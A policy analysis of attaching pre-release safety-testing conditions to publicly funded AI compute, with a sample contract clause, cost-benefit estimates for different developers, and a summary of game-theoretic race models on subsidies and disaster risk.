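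Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying only a set of US organisations could use it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

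In 2024 the US and UK governments signed a memorandum on developing tests together, announced in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, they later pledged to advance the partnership between their testing institutes. Neither document prevented the US from claiming first access to models. The Bletchley statement supported that claim to some extent, because it made governments responsible for evaluating models developed in their own countries.

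The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the next day that access would continue, and credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

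A contract would have helped only a little. If Anthropic had owed UK AISI early access under a British contract, it could have told the White House that withholding access would breach the contract. But it might well have decided that annoying its own government was worse. And if the US had used export controls, as it did in June, a British court would have been unlikely to make the company break American law. Testers are better placed with a model trained on Isambard-AI, because its weights are already in Britain when they ask for them.

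### Turning a promise into a clause

A binding contract generally needs an exchange, an intention to be bound and terms clear enough to apply. Here the exchange is public compute for safety testing, and one sentence can state the intention, so most of the drafting work is in making the terms clear. If an agreement says only that cooperation "may include" something, a court would find it hard to decide what counts as a breach.

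Testing terms could borrow from the model contracts that the US Department of Energy published in March 2026 for its Genesis Mission, a programme on AI for science. *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* (2026) combines a funding agreement with separate appendices on milestones, patents and data rights. Some appendices come in alternative versions, such as "open" or "proprietary" data rights. A testing appendix could likewise have a light version for most projects and a full one for large awards or hazardous subjects.

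The contract first needs to define which models it covers. "Major new models", the phrase used for the 2024 US memoranda, lets a company decide that an update is not major, and Mythos 5.1 is the kind of update that could cause this dispute. For a compute award, it is simpler to cover the models that the award helped to train and their later versions.

A notice period needs a date to count back from. The British memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specify a number of days or require access before release. "Release" is also ambiguous, because a company can give a model to selected customers for months without launching it. The period should end when anyone outside the developer, other than contractors helping to build the model, first gets to use it.

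The form of access matters as much as the date. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards under the US agreements, which suggests that they do not always do so. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work in 2025 in which developers gave British and American testers deep access to their systems. A contract clause can require developers to provide a version without safeguards, the technical documents and some of an engineer's time.

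Confidentiality terms should list who may see the model. Under the US agreements, evaluators from across government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce collects their feedback. This brings in expertise, but a start-up will want to know how many agencies will handle its most valuable files.

The contract also has to limit what officials do with the results. A company in a dispute with one ministry will worry that its poor test score could reach that ministry. Sovereign AI, which also invests in start-ups, should not be able to use a confidential test failure to negotiate a lower share price. The promise to Google DeepMind about competitive processes could be adapted to forbid such uses.

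Two kinds of liability need separate contract terms. If testers lose the model's weights through carelessness, the government should compensate the developer. The Google DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments, so it does not provide for such compensation. If the model later harms someone, the developer should remain responsible and should not be able to use a completed test as a defence.

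The clause also has to cover delays by either side. If the developer delivers late, the testing period should start late, and if the testers miss their deadline, the developer may release the model, as under Gottheimer's bill. The penalty for breach should be large enough to notice but related to the award, because English courts refuse to enforce sums out of all proportion to the interest they protect. If the funder releases compute in instalments, it could use milestones, as the Department of Energy's template does, and make delivery of a test version one of them.

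Finally, the contract should name the tester, because the body that signs the award will not run the tests. A 1999 English statute allows a contract to give enforcement rights to a named body that did not sign it, so UK AISI could enforce the testing terms itself if a developer refused access.

### A sample term

The following terms might suit Larkfield's award of a million GPU-hours. "The Institute" means UK AISI or whichever body takes over its work, and "the Funder" means the body that awards the compute.

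1. This term covers any model containing parameters that the Recipient trained with the award, and every later version. It also covers any model that the Recipient deliberately trains on a covered model's outputs. The Recipient must pass these duties on to anyone who buys a covered model.
2. The Recipient will tell the Institute 60 days before it plans to give a covered model to anyone outside the company, other than contractors working on it. It will deliver the model at least 30 days before that date.
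3. The Recipient will supply the version it plans to release, a version without safeguards, the technical documents and an engineer to answer questions. The Institute may run the tests on the public machine.
4. Only the agencies listed in the annex may see the model or the full results. The Institute will delete its copies within 30 days of finishing. It may publish a summary after giving the Recipient ten days to identify trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
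5. The Institute will send its findings to the Recipient and the listed agencies. The Recipient will reply in writing before release, saying what it will change and why it will leave anything else alone. No agency may use the findings to award contracts or make investments.
6. The 30 days begin when the Institute has everything listed in paragraph 3. If the Institute finds a serious danger, it may extend the period once, by 30 days. If it misses a deadline, the Recipient may release the model.
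7. A completed test does not certify that a model is safe, and the Recipient remains responsible for it. The Funder will compensate the Recipient, up to an agreed limit, if the Institute's carelessness exposes the weights.
8. If another government asks the Recipient to withhold a covered model, the Recipient will tell the Institute within two working days. It may withhold the model only if the law requires it to.
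9. If the Recipient breaks this term, the Funder may stop the remaining compute, reclaim up to the full value of the award and refuse new awards for three years. The Institute may enforce paragraphs 2 to 5 itself.

The longest compulsory wait is 60 days from the delivery of a complete package, and most projects would wait 30. Larkfield could give its 60-day notice while it was still training the model, so the notice need not delay it. If it finished training in March, as in the earlier example, and delivered the model immediately, it could launch in April unless the testers found a serious danger.

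The paragraph on other governments would not have restored UK AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not train that model with a British award. It would matter for a British start-up that later moved to the US or was bought by an American company.

### Firmer promises or thinner cooperation

Supporters of a contract can point out that voluntary access ended quickly in September 2026, after one request from the White House, and that the two original US memoranda changed after a new administration took office. This shows that voluntary promises are weak, but not that contractual ones would be honoured, because no compute contract with a testing clause is known to exist. A developer might pay the penalty rather than allow testing, or the funder might never demand payment.

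A contract could also weaken cooperation if developers who now help willingly do only the minimum their lawyers advise. Some of what developers have offered would be hard to write into a contract. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes joint research on how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised to share its proprietary models, data and ideas. A court could order a company to deliver a model, but a promise to share ideas would be hard to enforce.

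So far there is no example of a developer that became less cooperative after signing a contract. The closest evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic moved from broad public commitments to signed memoranda and gave the US government more access. But the memoranda were voluntary, and companies that already wanted to cooperate were the most likely to sign.

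Some developers may prefer firm terms. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives wanted rules rather than case-by-case decisions about access. They had reason to, because the government had begun approving which partners could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models. The White House called this voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that CNBC's sources disagreed. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies outside the White House briefings might not volunteer for review. Those companies could plan more easily around a published clause that set a maximum delay.

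A contract might also lower expectations for companies that take no public compute. Testing could start to look like something a developer does in return for an award, and a company that pays for its own chips could say it has no duty to allow testing. No study or case shows this happening. The risk is probably small for supercomputer awards, since few people would judge OpenAI by what a university spin-out agreed to. The risk is greater for federal land, where the recipients would compete with the companies that now volunteer. The government could reduce the risk by stating in each contract that it expects every frontier developer to offer the same access, with or without an award.

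Officials could also collect the missing evidence with little effort. For every model it tests, UK AISI could record how many days before release it received the model, whether the safeguards were off and how quickly the developer's engineers answered questions. If developers under contract began delivering models on the last permitted day and answering slowly, while those who volunteered did not, the funder could change the terms before its next round of awards.

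## Which developers would accept the bargain

A testing clause has no effect until a developer signs it. A developer offered public compute on condition of a safety test will weigh what the compute is worth against what the test is likely to cost, and should sign if

V > D + S + R + F.

- V is the value of the compute compared with the developer's next-best option. For a company that would otherwise rent chips, it is the rent saved. For one that could not afford them, it is what the project itself is worth.
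- D is the cost of delay: the number of days the test adds before release, times the income lost per day. Days that overlap with the developer's own final checks cost nothing.
- S is the cost of disclosure. It includes staff time spent helping the testers and the expected loss if they leak the weights or publish an embarrassing result.
- R is the chance that government refuses to allow the release, times the loss if it does. Information-only testing makes this close to zero.
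- F is the chance that officials later use their hold over the compute to ask for something else, times the cost of giving in.

Only V and D have anything like a market price, so the figures for the other three in the examples below are assumptions.

### Three developers and the price of a GPU-hour

Rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip of the same generation as Isambard-AI's, are a reasonable guide to what an hour on the machine is worth. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a surge in demand for GPUs in the spring of 2026. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, cites the firm's figures showing that rents on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

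Other prices differ widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised rate of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some cheaper models. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud charged $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance. The examples use $2.35.

A university group with UKRI's entry-level award of 10,000 GPU-hours receives compute worth $23,500. It has no sales to lose, but if a 30-day wait idled two researchers at a cost of $15,000 and preparing the model for testers took another $10,000 of staff time, the test would cost $25,000, slightly more than the award is worth, and the group should decline. With 50,000 hours, the smallest award in Britain's 2026 open call, the compute is worth $117,500 and the group should accept. At these costs, the group would break even at about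 10,600 hours.

Researchers can usually do other work while they wait, and a light test takes only one or two weeks, so the true break-even point is probably lower. Still, requiring a full test for every small award would drive away some of the people public supercomputers are meant to serve.

A start-up that needs nearly all of Isambard-AI for three months would use 11.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $26.8 million to rent. If the company expects $20 million in sales in the model's first year, a 30-day wait costs it $1.6 million. Allowing $1 million for disclosure and $2 million for future demands brings the total to $4.6 million, about a sixth of what the compute is worth. The wait alone would outweigh the award only if the company expected sales of more than $326 million a year.

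A deployment veto changes the calculation much more than a delay does. If a refusal would destroy a product worth $200 million, each percentage point of refusal risk costs the start-up an expected $2 million, and it should decline the bargain once that risk passes about 11%. The hypothetical test used earlier to compare a veto with information-only testing wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, so a start-up with a harmless product would be close to that threshold unless it expected to pass a second test or could repair the model.

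Governments can offer this much value fairly cheaply. South Korea's new national supercomputer, Hangang, has 8,496 GPUs and cost 382.5 billion won ($276 million), according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026). If Hangang stays busy and lasts eight years, as its predecessor did, it will have cost about 46 cents per GPU-hour to build, or 93 cents if its chips are obsolete in four years. Electricity and staff cost extra, but the gap between building cost and market rent leaves a government room to ask for something in return.

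Public compute is worth much less to a frontier laboratory relative to its revenue. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, a recent month's sales scaled up to a year, at over $25 billion in April 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, a company takes in $26.8 million, the rental value of three months on Isambard-AI, in less than four hours.

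A 30-day wait costs the laboratory only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in during that time, because its existing models continue to sell. If the new model would raise revenue by 5%, the wait costs about $103 million at the April figure and $267 million at the August one. At the August figure, the wait costs more than the compute is worth even if the new model raises revenue by just 0.5%. These estimates are rough, because revenue is not profit and some customers would buy a month later, but halving the cost of the wait would not change the laboratory's decision.

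| Developer | Award in GPU-hours | Value at $1.60, $2.35 and $5.97 | Expected cost of an information-only test | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group, entry-level award | 10,000 | $16,000, $23,500, $59,700 | $25,000 | Only at the highest price |
| University group, open call | 50,000 | $80,000, $117,500, $298,500 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Start-up | 11.4 million | $18.2 million, $26.8 million, $68.1 million | $4.6 million | Yes |
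| Frontier laboratory | 11.4 million | $18.2 million, $26.8 million, $68.1 million | At least $103 million, for the wait alone | No |

A laboratory that already gives government testers 30 days with each model might accept the condition for a modest award of compute, because it would add no delay and would only remove the laboratory's freedom to skip the test next time. But the government would get few tests that it was not already getting.

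### Why land and power are different

The rental market sets the value of machine time, but the revenue a developer loses while waiting for a test grows with its sales. Above some size, every company therefore does better to rent its own chips. The value of a site with electricity, however, also grows with sales. If the site lets a laboratory release its next model six months sooner and the test delays the release by one month, the laboratory gains five months of extra revenue, whether the model brings in $100 million a month or $300 million.

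Testing delays can eventually use up the time a developer gains from a public site. A lease may last a decade or more, and the developer will want to release many models in that time. If the site speeds up only the first model, by six months, and testing delays every model by 30 days, six tests cancel the gain. A developer releasing two major models a year would reach that point after three years. Drafters can prevent this by letting the government's test run at the same time as the developer's own final checks.

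A laboratory must also be short of power to accept the bargain. If it can get a comparable private site a month later, the public site saves only that month, and the first safety test uses up the time saved.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

A testing condition would fit most easily into a programme like South Korea's. In 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT started a contest to build a Korean foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt). The ministry gives the selected teams GPUs, data and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company", and it narrows the field through evaluations every six months until 2027, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's summary.

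Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage passed the second evaluation in August 2026. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reported that the government would raise its support from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips to about 1,000. The B200, a generation newer than Isambard-AI's chips, rented for $4.95 an hour in April, according to Tunguz, an investor who follows the market. If each team gets a thousand chips for half a year, its award is worth about $22 million at that price, close to the start-up's in the example above.

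The contest's reported terms include no testing condition, though safety counts slightly towards the score. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the second evaluation's 100 points comprised 35 from expert reviewers, 25 from users, 25 from a global performance index and 15 from a state agency's test. The test covered seven areas, including safety, mathematics and Korean, so safety was worth about two points if the areas had equal weight. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on the test and the best scored 13.4, so it can hardly have affected who went through.

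The experts also assessed safety, and LG's team did well on managing AI risks, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. LG AI Research advertised an average of 94.6 on two safety benchmarks, one of which covers Korean and global safety standards. A company that expects a good result may see a government test as free publicity, which makes S smaller and could even make it a benefit.

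South Korea has a safety institute, but it has no role in the reported scoring. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes how the institute examines Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after release, and that no legal channel existed for taking in a model earlier. A clause in the compute agreements could create such a channel for the teams in the contest.

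The Korean government's first published safety evaluation was of a Kakao model, as MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported. Kakao had failed to make the contest's shortlist, so it was not receiving compute from the programme.

The ministry, defending its own record, told Money Today that such publications were rare everywhere and that Japan, Canada and several other governments had produced none. It credited Britain with only two, both joint projects with the US, but the same article describes a separate British report on an OpenAI model.

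The missing condition matters more in a second Korean competition. In August two consortia applied to build a model specialised in cybersecurity, inspired by Anthropic's Mythos. The winner would receive 256 B200 chips, worth up to about $9 million in rent, in stages over ten months. Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026) lists the criteria as technical ability and experience (30 points), development goals (30) and marketability and impact (40). A model that finds software flaws for defenders could also find them for attackers, and the institute already tests models for that risk.

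### A strict rule on origin, and the companies that stayed away

The Korean government did strictly enforce one condition, that Korean engineers design and train the model from scratch rather than fine-tune a foreign one. In January 2026 Naver Cloud, part of the country's best-known internet company, finished among the top four on total score but lost its place because the ministry decided that its model's weights did not meet this condition (ZDNet Korea, *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과*, 2026).

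South Korea withdrew compute from a national champion because of a fact about the model itself, which partly answers the doubt about whether a government would do so. It was easier there than it would be elsewhere, because the ministry had already planned to eliminate teams and had others to support. Each further batch of chips also depends on the latest six-monthly evaluation, so a team's model is examined before the team has used its whole award.

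The ministry then reopened one place. Naver Cloud, NC AI, Kakao and the telecoms company KT all declined to apply. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), people in the industry and a professor said that companies saw little return for the risk, that running a large consortium was a burden for small firms, and that the contest had come to look like an exchange of accusations. The contest had no safety test, so the episode cannot show whether one would have put companies off. It does show that established companies will turn down free chips when they think public failure would hurt them.

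The start-up Motif Technologies took the place. In August its model ranked tenth on the global performance index, but the ministry eliminated it because it scored lower on usability. This roughly fits the acceptance condition, since a small company took a risk that larger companies refused. But two of the larger companies had just lost, which gave them a separate reason to stay away.

Naver returned in August as the leader of one of the two cybersecurity consortia, so it had no objection to state compute as such.

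Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July that Korean developers were receiving the equivalent of 500 to 735 GPUs, while a model like Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026). The Korean government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier programme from March 2027, including 3.9 trillion won for that many chips. Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reported that companies must match the investment with private money and that the ministry had not published the application criteria as of 5 October.

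In July, Bae said of frontier models, "They're almost like nuclear weapons", and a minister who believes that has good reason to want them tested. With an offer this large, the government could require a demanding test without losing many Korean applicants, since few could raise the money alone. But the state would be buying shares, which would give it an interest in a quick release.

### What developers say they want

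Some of the largest laboratories asked for binding rules in 2026, and Anthropic even drafted a law. That does not mean Anthropic would accept a compulsory test as a condition of leasing public compute. A law makes every competitor wait, so customers who want the newest model have nowhere else to go, whereas a condition on public compute delays only the developer that signs the lease. A laboratory would therefore lose much less business from the same 30-day wait under a general law, and a company can sincerely support the law but refuse the lease.

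The 14-day window that OpenAI, Anthropic and others reportedly sought from the White House was a negotiating position, but it suggests that the length of testing matters to developers too, as it does in the acceptance condition. A laboratory that wants 14 days in a voluntary scheme would presumably want something substantial in return for accepting a compulsory 60.

Developers of open-weight models might object more strongly. At the White House meeting on 4 August, officials and companies discussed exempting such models from the voluntary tests, Money Today reported. If they are exempted, a developer such as Meta would have to wait for government testing only if it signed a compute agreement, so the entire delay would be a reason not to sign.

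Start-ups have said less in public, but the heavy demand for Sovereign AI's compute suggests that many would accept testing to get it. Nobody has asked the applicants directly. UKRI or Sovereign AI could do so on the next application form, without letting the answers affect who gets compute, and learn within one round how many would object.

### The fear of other demands

Some companies fear that officials who control their compute would use that control to win unrelated disputes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence that this fear is justified. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's sales to other businesses as well as its dealings with the military.

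Anthropic faced this pressure without any compute bargain. The Pentagon used its powers over its own contractors, and declining a public supercomputer or a federal site would not have protected the company. F should count only the extra risk the bargain creates, which depends on how much the developer would lose if officials turned against it. A university group would lose its remaining compute hours, while a start-up halfway through a three-month training run might lose the model.

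A laboratory on federal land could lose far more, because it cannot take buildings and power lines with it. Suppose it spends $10 billion on structures there and expects the site to bring in five months of extra revenue, or about $1.3 billion at the August figure. An extra 13% chance of losing the structures would cancel that gain. The site that makes a laboratory willing to accept a test also gives the government the most power over it afterwards.

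Supporters of the bargain reply that narrow, published terms would limit the danger. The contract could list the only grounds on which government may suspend access to the compute, and bar any department in dispute with the developer from making that decision. It could also let the developer keep working while a court decides. The sample term for Larkfield already forbids agencies to use test findings when awarding contracts or making investments. Officials could still pressure a company by other means, as the Pentagon did, but they could not easily present an unrelated demand as part of the safety test.

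Korean developers have accepted less settled terms. The ministry planned to keep four teams after the first evaluation, but kept three and then added one. It moved the choice of the two finalists from the end of 2026 to February 2027. When it announced which teams had reached the third evaluation, it had not settled the scoring, though it promised to consult them. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported concern about whether the winners would still get the support originally promised, now that the frontier programme exists. All three remaining teams were still taking part in October despite the changes, but these were changes to a competition they hoped to win. They would find an unexpected demand for access to their models harder to accept.

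A cautious company would not rely on Britain's standard terms as they stand, because the University of Bristol can revise Isambard-AI's terms online. Officials could therefore add demands after a developer had committed to the machine. A funder that wants developers to accept a test should fix the terms for the life of each award and apply changes only to new awards.

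## Does subsidised compute make developers safer? A formal model

A developer that accepts public compute might use it to make its models safer, or to build a stronger model sooner, which would push its rivals to hurry too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how the price of compute affects that choice.

### How the model works

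Several developers race to build a valuable and possibly dangerous technology. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that its system causes a disaster. A disaster hurts every developer, whoever causes it. The developers choose simultaneously, and the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

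For each developer:

- p = B × Xₚ^β. Performance, p, depends on Xₚ, the compute the developer spends on it. B is the developer's productivity, and β sets how quickly performance grows with extra compute.
- s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ. Safety, s, depends on Xₛ, the compute spent on safety. A and α do the same jobs as B and β, and θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.
- s ÷ (1 + s) is the chance that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 9, the chance is 90%.
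- q = p ÷ (the sum of all developers' p) is the developer's chance of winning.
- σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, which is all the developers' individual chances multiplied together.
- u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ) is the developer's expected payoff. Winning is worth 1, a disaster costs the developer d, and r is the price of a unit of compute.

In a second version of the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

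The "safety tax" in the paper's subtitle is AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A high θ means a high tax. If θ is zero or negative, there is little or no tax, as when customers refuse to buy a self-driving car unless it is safe.

### Changing the price for everyone

When developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Otherwise a higher price makes things worse, and a subsidy for everyone helps. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its formula and conclusion agree with the version here.)

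Extra compute increases both safety and performance, but higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the factor is about 0.84. A developer that started with s at 9 would fall to about 7.6, and its chance of avoiding a disaster would drop from 90% to 88%.

The answer therefore depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues vary across their examples but do not estimate. They cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models grow, which would favour subsidies. But harmlessness in a chatbot is very different from avoiding the disasters that their formal model is about.

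### Subsidising one developer

In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as the funder likes. Once its rivals have almost no chance of winning, the favoured developer gains little from more performance and can put its cheap compute into safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk, because the race stays close and the extra compute speeds it up. The result for large subsidies assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep rushing even without competition.

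If one developer is more productive than the other, which one it is better to subsidise depends on the safety tax. When the tax is moderately high, subsidising the stronger developer works best because it widens the lead and takes pressure off the leader, whereas helping the weaker one narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners. When the tax is very high, the best choice in the paper's example is no subsidy. When it is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap can push the one behind to skimp. It is then safer to help the weaker developer, at least if any developer can cause a disaster.

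Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more careful developer is not always safe. In their model, a developer could count as more careful either because it thinks safety is hard to achieve or because it stands to lose more from a disaster.

Suppose a funder subsidises compute for a developer that fears disaster somewhat more than its rival does. The recipient spends part of the subsidy on performance. The less worried rival reacts strongly to competition and moves its own money from safety to performance, and the recipient's extra safety spending may not make up for that. If the funder subsidises the less careful developer instead, total risk may be lower, because that developer feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its more careful rival cuts safety less.

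The answer changes when developers' beliefs about safety differ greatly. If one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise its competitor, though in the model this holds reliably only when the winner alone can cause a disaster. Britain's AIRR reviewers, who score applicants on responsible research, are more likely to be choosing between developers that differ only a little. In this model, picking the slightly more responsible one does not guarantee a safer outcome.

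Some experimental evidence supports the idea that developers copy each other's recklessness. In an exploratory analysis of a simplified race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player was more likely to make an unsafe choice after its opponent had made one.

### A worked case

This example has two identical developers and uses illustrative values, with α, β and d at 0.5, θ at 1.5, B and r at 1, and A at about 4.04. In equilibrium each developer buys the same amount of compute, set at 100 units, uses half of it for safety and has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Solving the equations again at other prices gives the following results.

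| Price of compute | First developer's chance of winning | Disaster risk from first developer | Disaster risk from second developer | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price for both | 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 81.0% |
| Half price for both | 50% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 79.9% |
| Half price for the first only | 56% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 80.7% |
| One-hundredth of the price for the first only | 82% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 84.8% |

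The half-price subsidy makes both developers slightly more dangerous, including the one that didn't receive it. A subsidy improves safety only if it makes the compute nearly free. If θ were 1, with the same 90% starting point, half price for one developer would slightly raise the chance of no disaster, to 81.2%.

### Adding a testing condition

Jensen and colleagues did not study a conditional subsidy, but they suggested as future work a contract in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for discounted compute. No later paper appears to have modelled that exact contract. The nearest is *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a voluntary scheme, funded by profits from the race, that would pay for safety research. The analysis below therefore extends the 2023 model rather than reporting its findings.

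A test could affect the recipient in two ways. If failing it has consequences, the test sets a minimum level of safety spending, because the recipient has to spend enough to pass. Waiting for the results also reduces the recipient's lead. To represent this, suppose that the recipient's performance counts for 10% less in the race, although its system is just as powerful and dangerous as before.

In the half-price case above, the recipient chooses to spend 107 units on safety and 84 on performance. The floor in the table below requires at least 150 units on safety.

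| Condition on the half-price compute | Recipient's chance of winning | Disaster risk from recipient | Disaster risk from rival | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 80.7% |
| Delay only | 54% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 80.5% |
| Floor only | 58% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 81.3% |
| Floor and delay | 55% | 9.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |

With the floor, the subsidy does slight good instead of slight harm. A delay alone makes the outcome slightly worse, because it cuts the recipient's lead and so makes the race closer. If the recipient had started well behind, a delay would probably ease the race instead. With both the floor and the delay, the recipient still keeps about half of what it gained from the subsidy, so it would have reason to sign.

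A floor on safety spending has an effect only if it is higher than what the recipient would spend anyway. The subsidy alone raises the recipient's safety spending from 50 units to 107, so a rule requiring it to double its previous safety budget, to 100, would change nothing. Testing that only provides information and cannot stop a release may set no floor.

The floor also leads the recipient to spend more on performance, 94 units instead of 84, because winning is worth more with a safer system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) found a similar reaction in a different model, where three labs race under an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute cut the risk to 53.6%, but the labs raised their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

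A condition on public compute binds only the recipient, and models differ on how much that achieves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one of the three labs cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if the same rule bound everyone.

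A floor can also backfire when the recipient builds on someone else's model, as Larkfield would if it adapted an open-weight model for chemistry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it and shares the revenue. If a weak safety standard applied only to the specialist, the creator could spend less on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard, and the final product could be less safe than with no rule. Suitable standards on both could make the product safer and leave both companies better off. One start-up's grant is unlikely to change how a large company trains its models, but a condition on hundreds of grants, or a national programme built around one supplier's model, might.

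### The assumptions that matter most

Jensen and colleagues analysed races between two developers, but with more developers the results can reverse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a critical number of firms below which giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, and above which it increases the risk. The model's warnings about rivals also depend on the recipient being in the race. A university group on Isambard-AI is not racing OpenAI, and giving it a million GPU-hours would not make OpenAI hurry. Such awards have almost no effect on rivals, so the remaining question is whether they make the recipient itself safer. The warnings apply more to federal land, where the state would be helping companies that compete closely with each other.

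The model assumes that developers know how much safety each unit of compute adds, or at least have a definite belief about it. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence of their long-term effectiveness. If extra spending adds little safety, requiring a minimum level of spending achieves little. Such a requirement would also be hard to enforce because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and safety research can also advance capabilities, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A test has an advantage here because it examines the finished system rather than the budget.

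The 2023 model has no regulator to audit developers, fine them or order a model off the market. The only outside influence is whoever sets the price of compute. A legal minimum safety standard for every developer would limit how far an unsubsidised rival could cut corners, which should make a modest subsidy less risky, but it would also leave less for a testing condition to add. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) found that audits and fines raise safety spending without public money but reduce the profits from adopting AI. Cheap compute could offset part of that loss.

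**The model has only one round.** Developers choose once and never see what their rivals do next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. In one pattern, the firm behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or the other firm catches up. Subsidising the firm behind could then end the leader's pause early. A one-round model cannot represent this effect, or a developer that behaves well until its award runs out.

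The 2023 results are also numerical. Jensen and colleagues tested each claim at many combinations of values and accepted it if it held at all of them, so they describe the claims as robust observations rather than proofs.

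## Can government institutes test the models?

The safety floor in the formal model assumes a tester who can tell whether a developer has met it. The tester would be UK AISI in Britain and CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST, in the US. UK AISI could probably take on a modest programme of compulsory tests if the rules exempted most models. CAISSI could not have done so in late 2026, and lack of money was only part of the reason.

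### Budgets, staff and models tested

UK AISI has about £66 million a year (Mint, *AI oversight*) and roughly 100 employees (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government would invest another £120 million ($161 million) in the institute, which is nearly two years of funding at the current rate.

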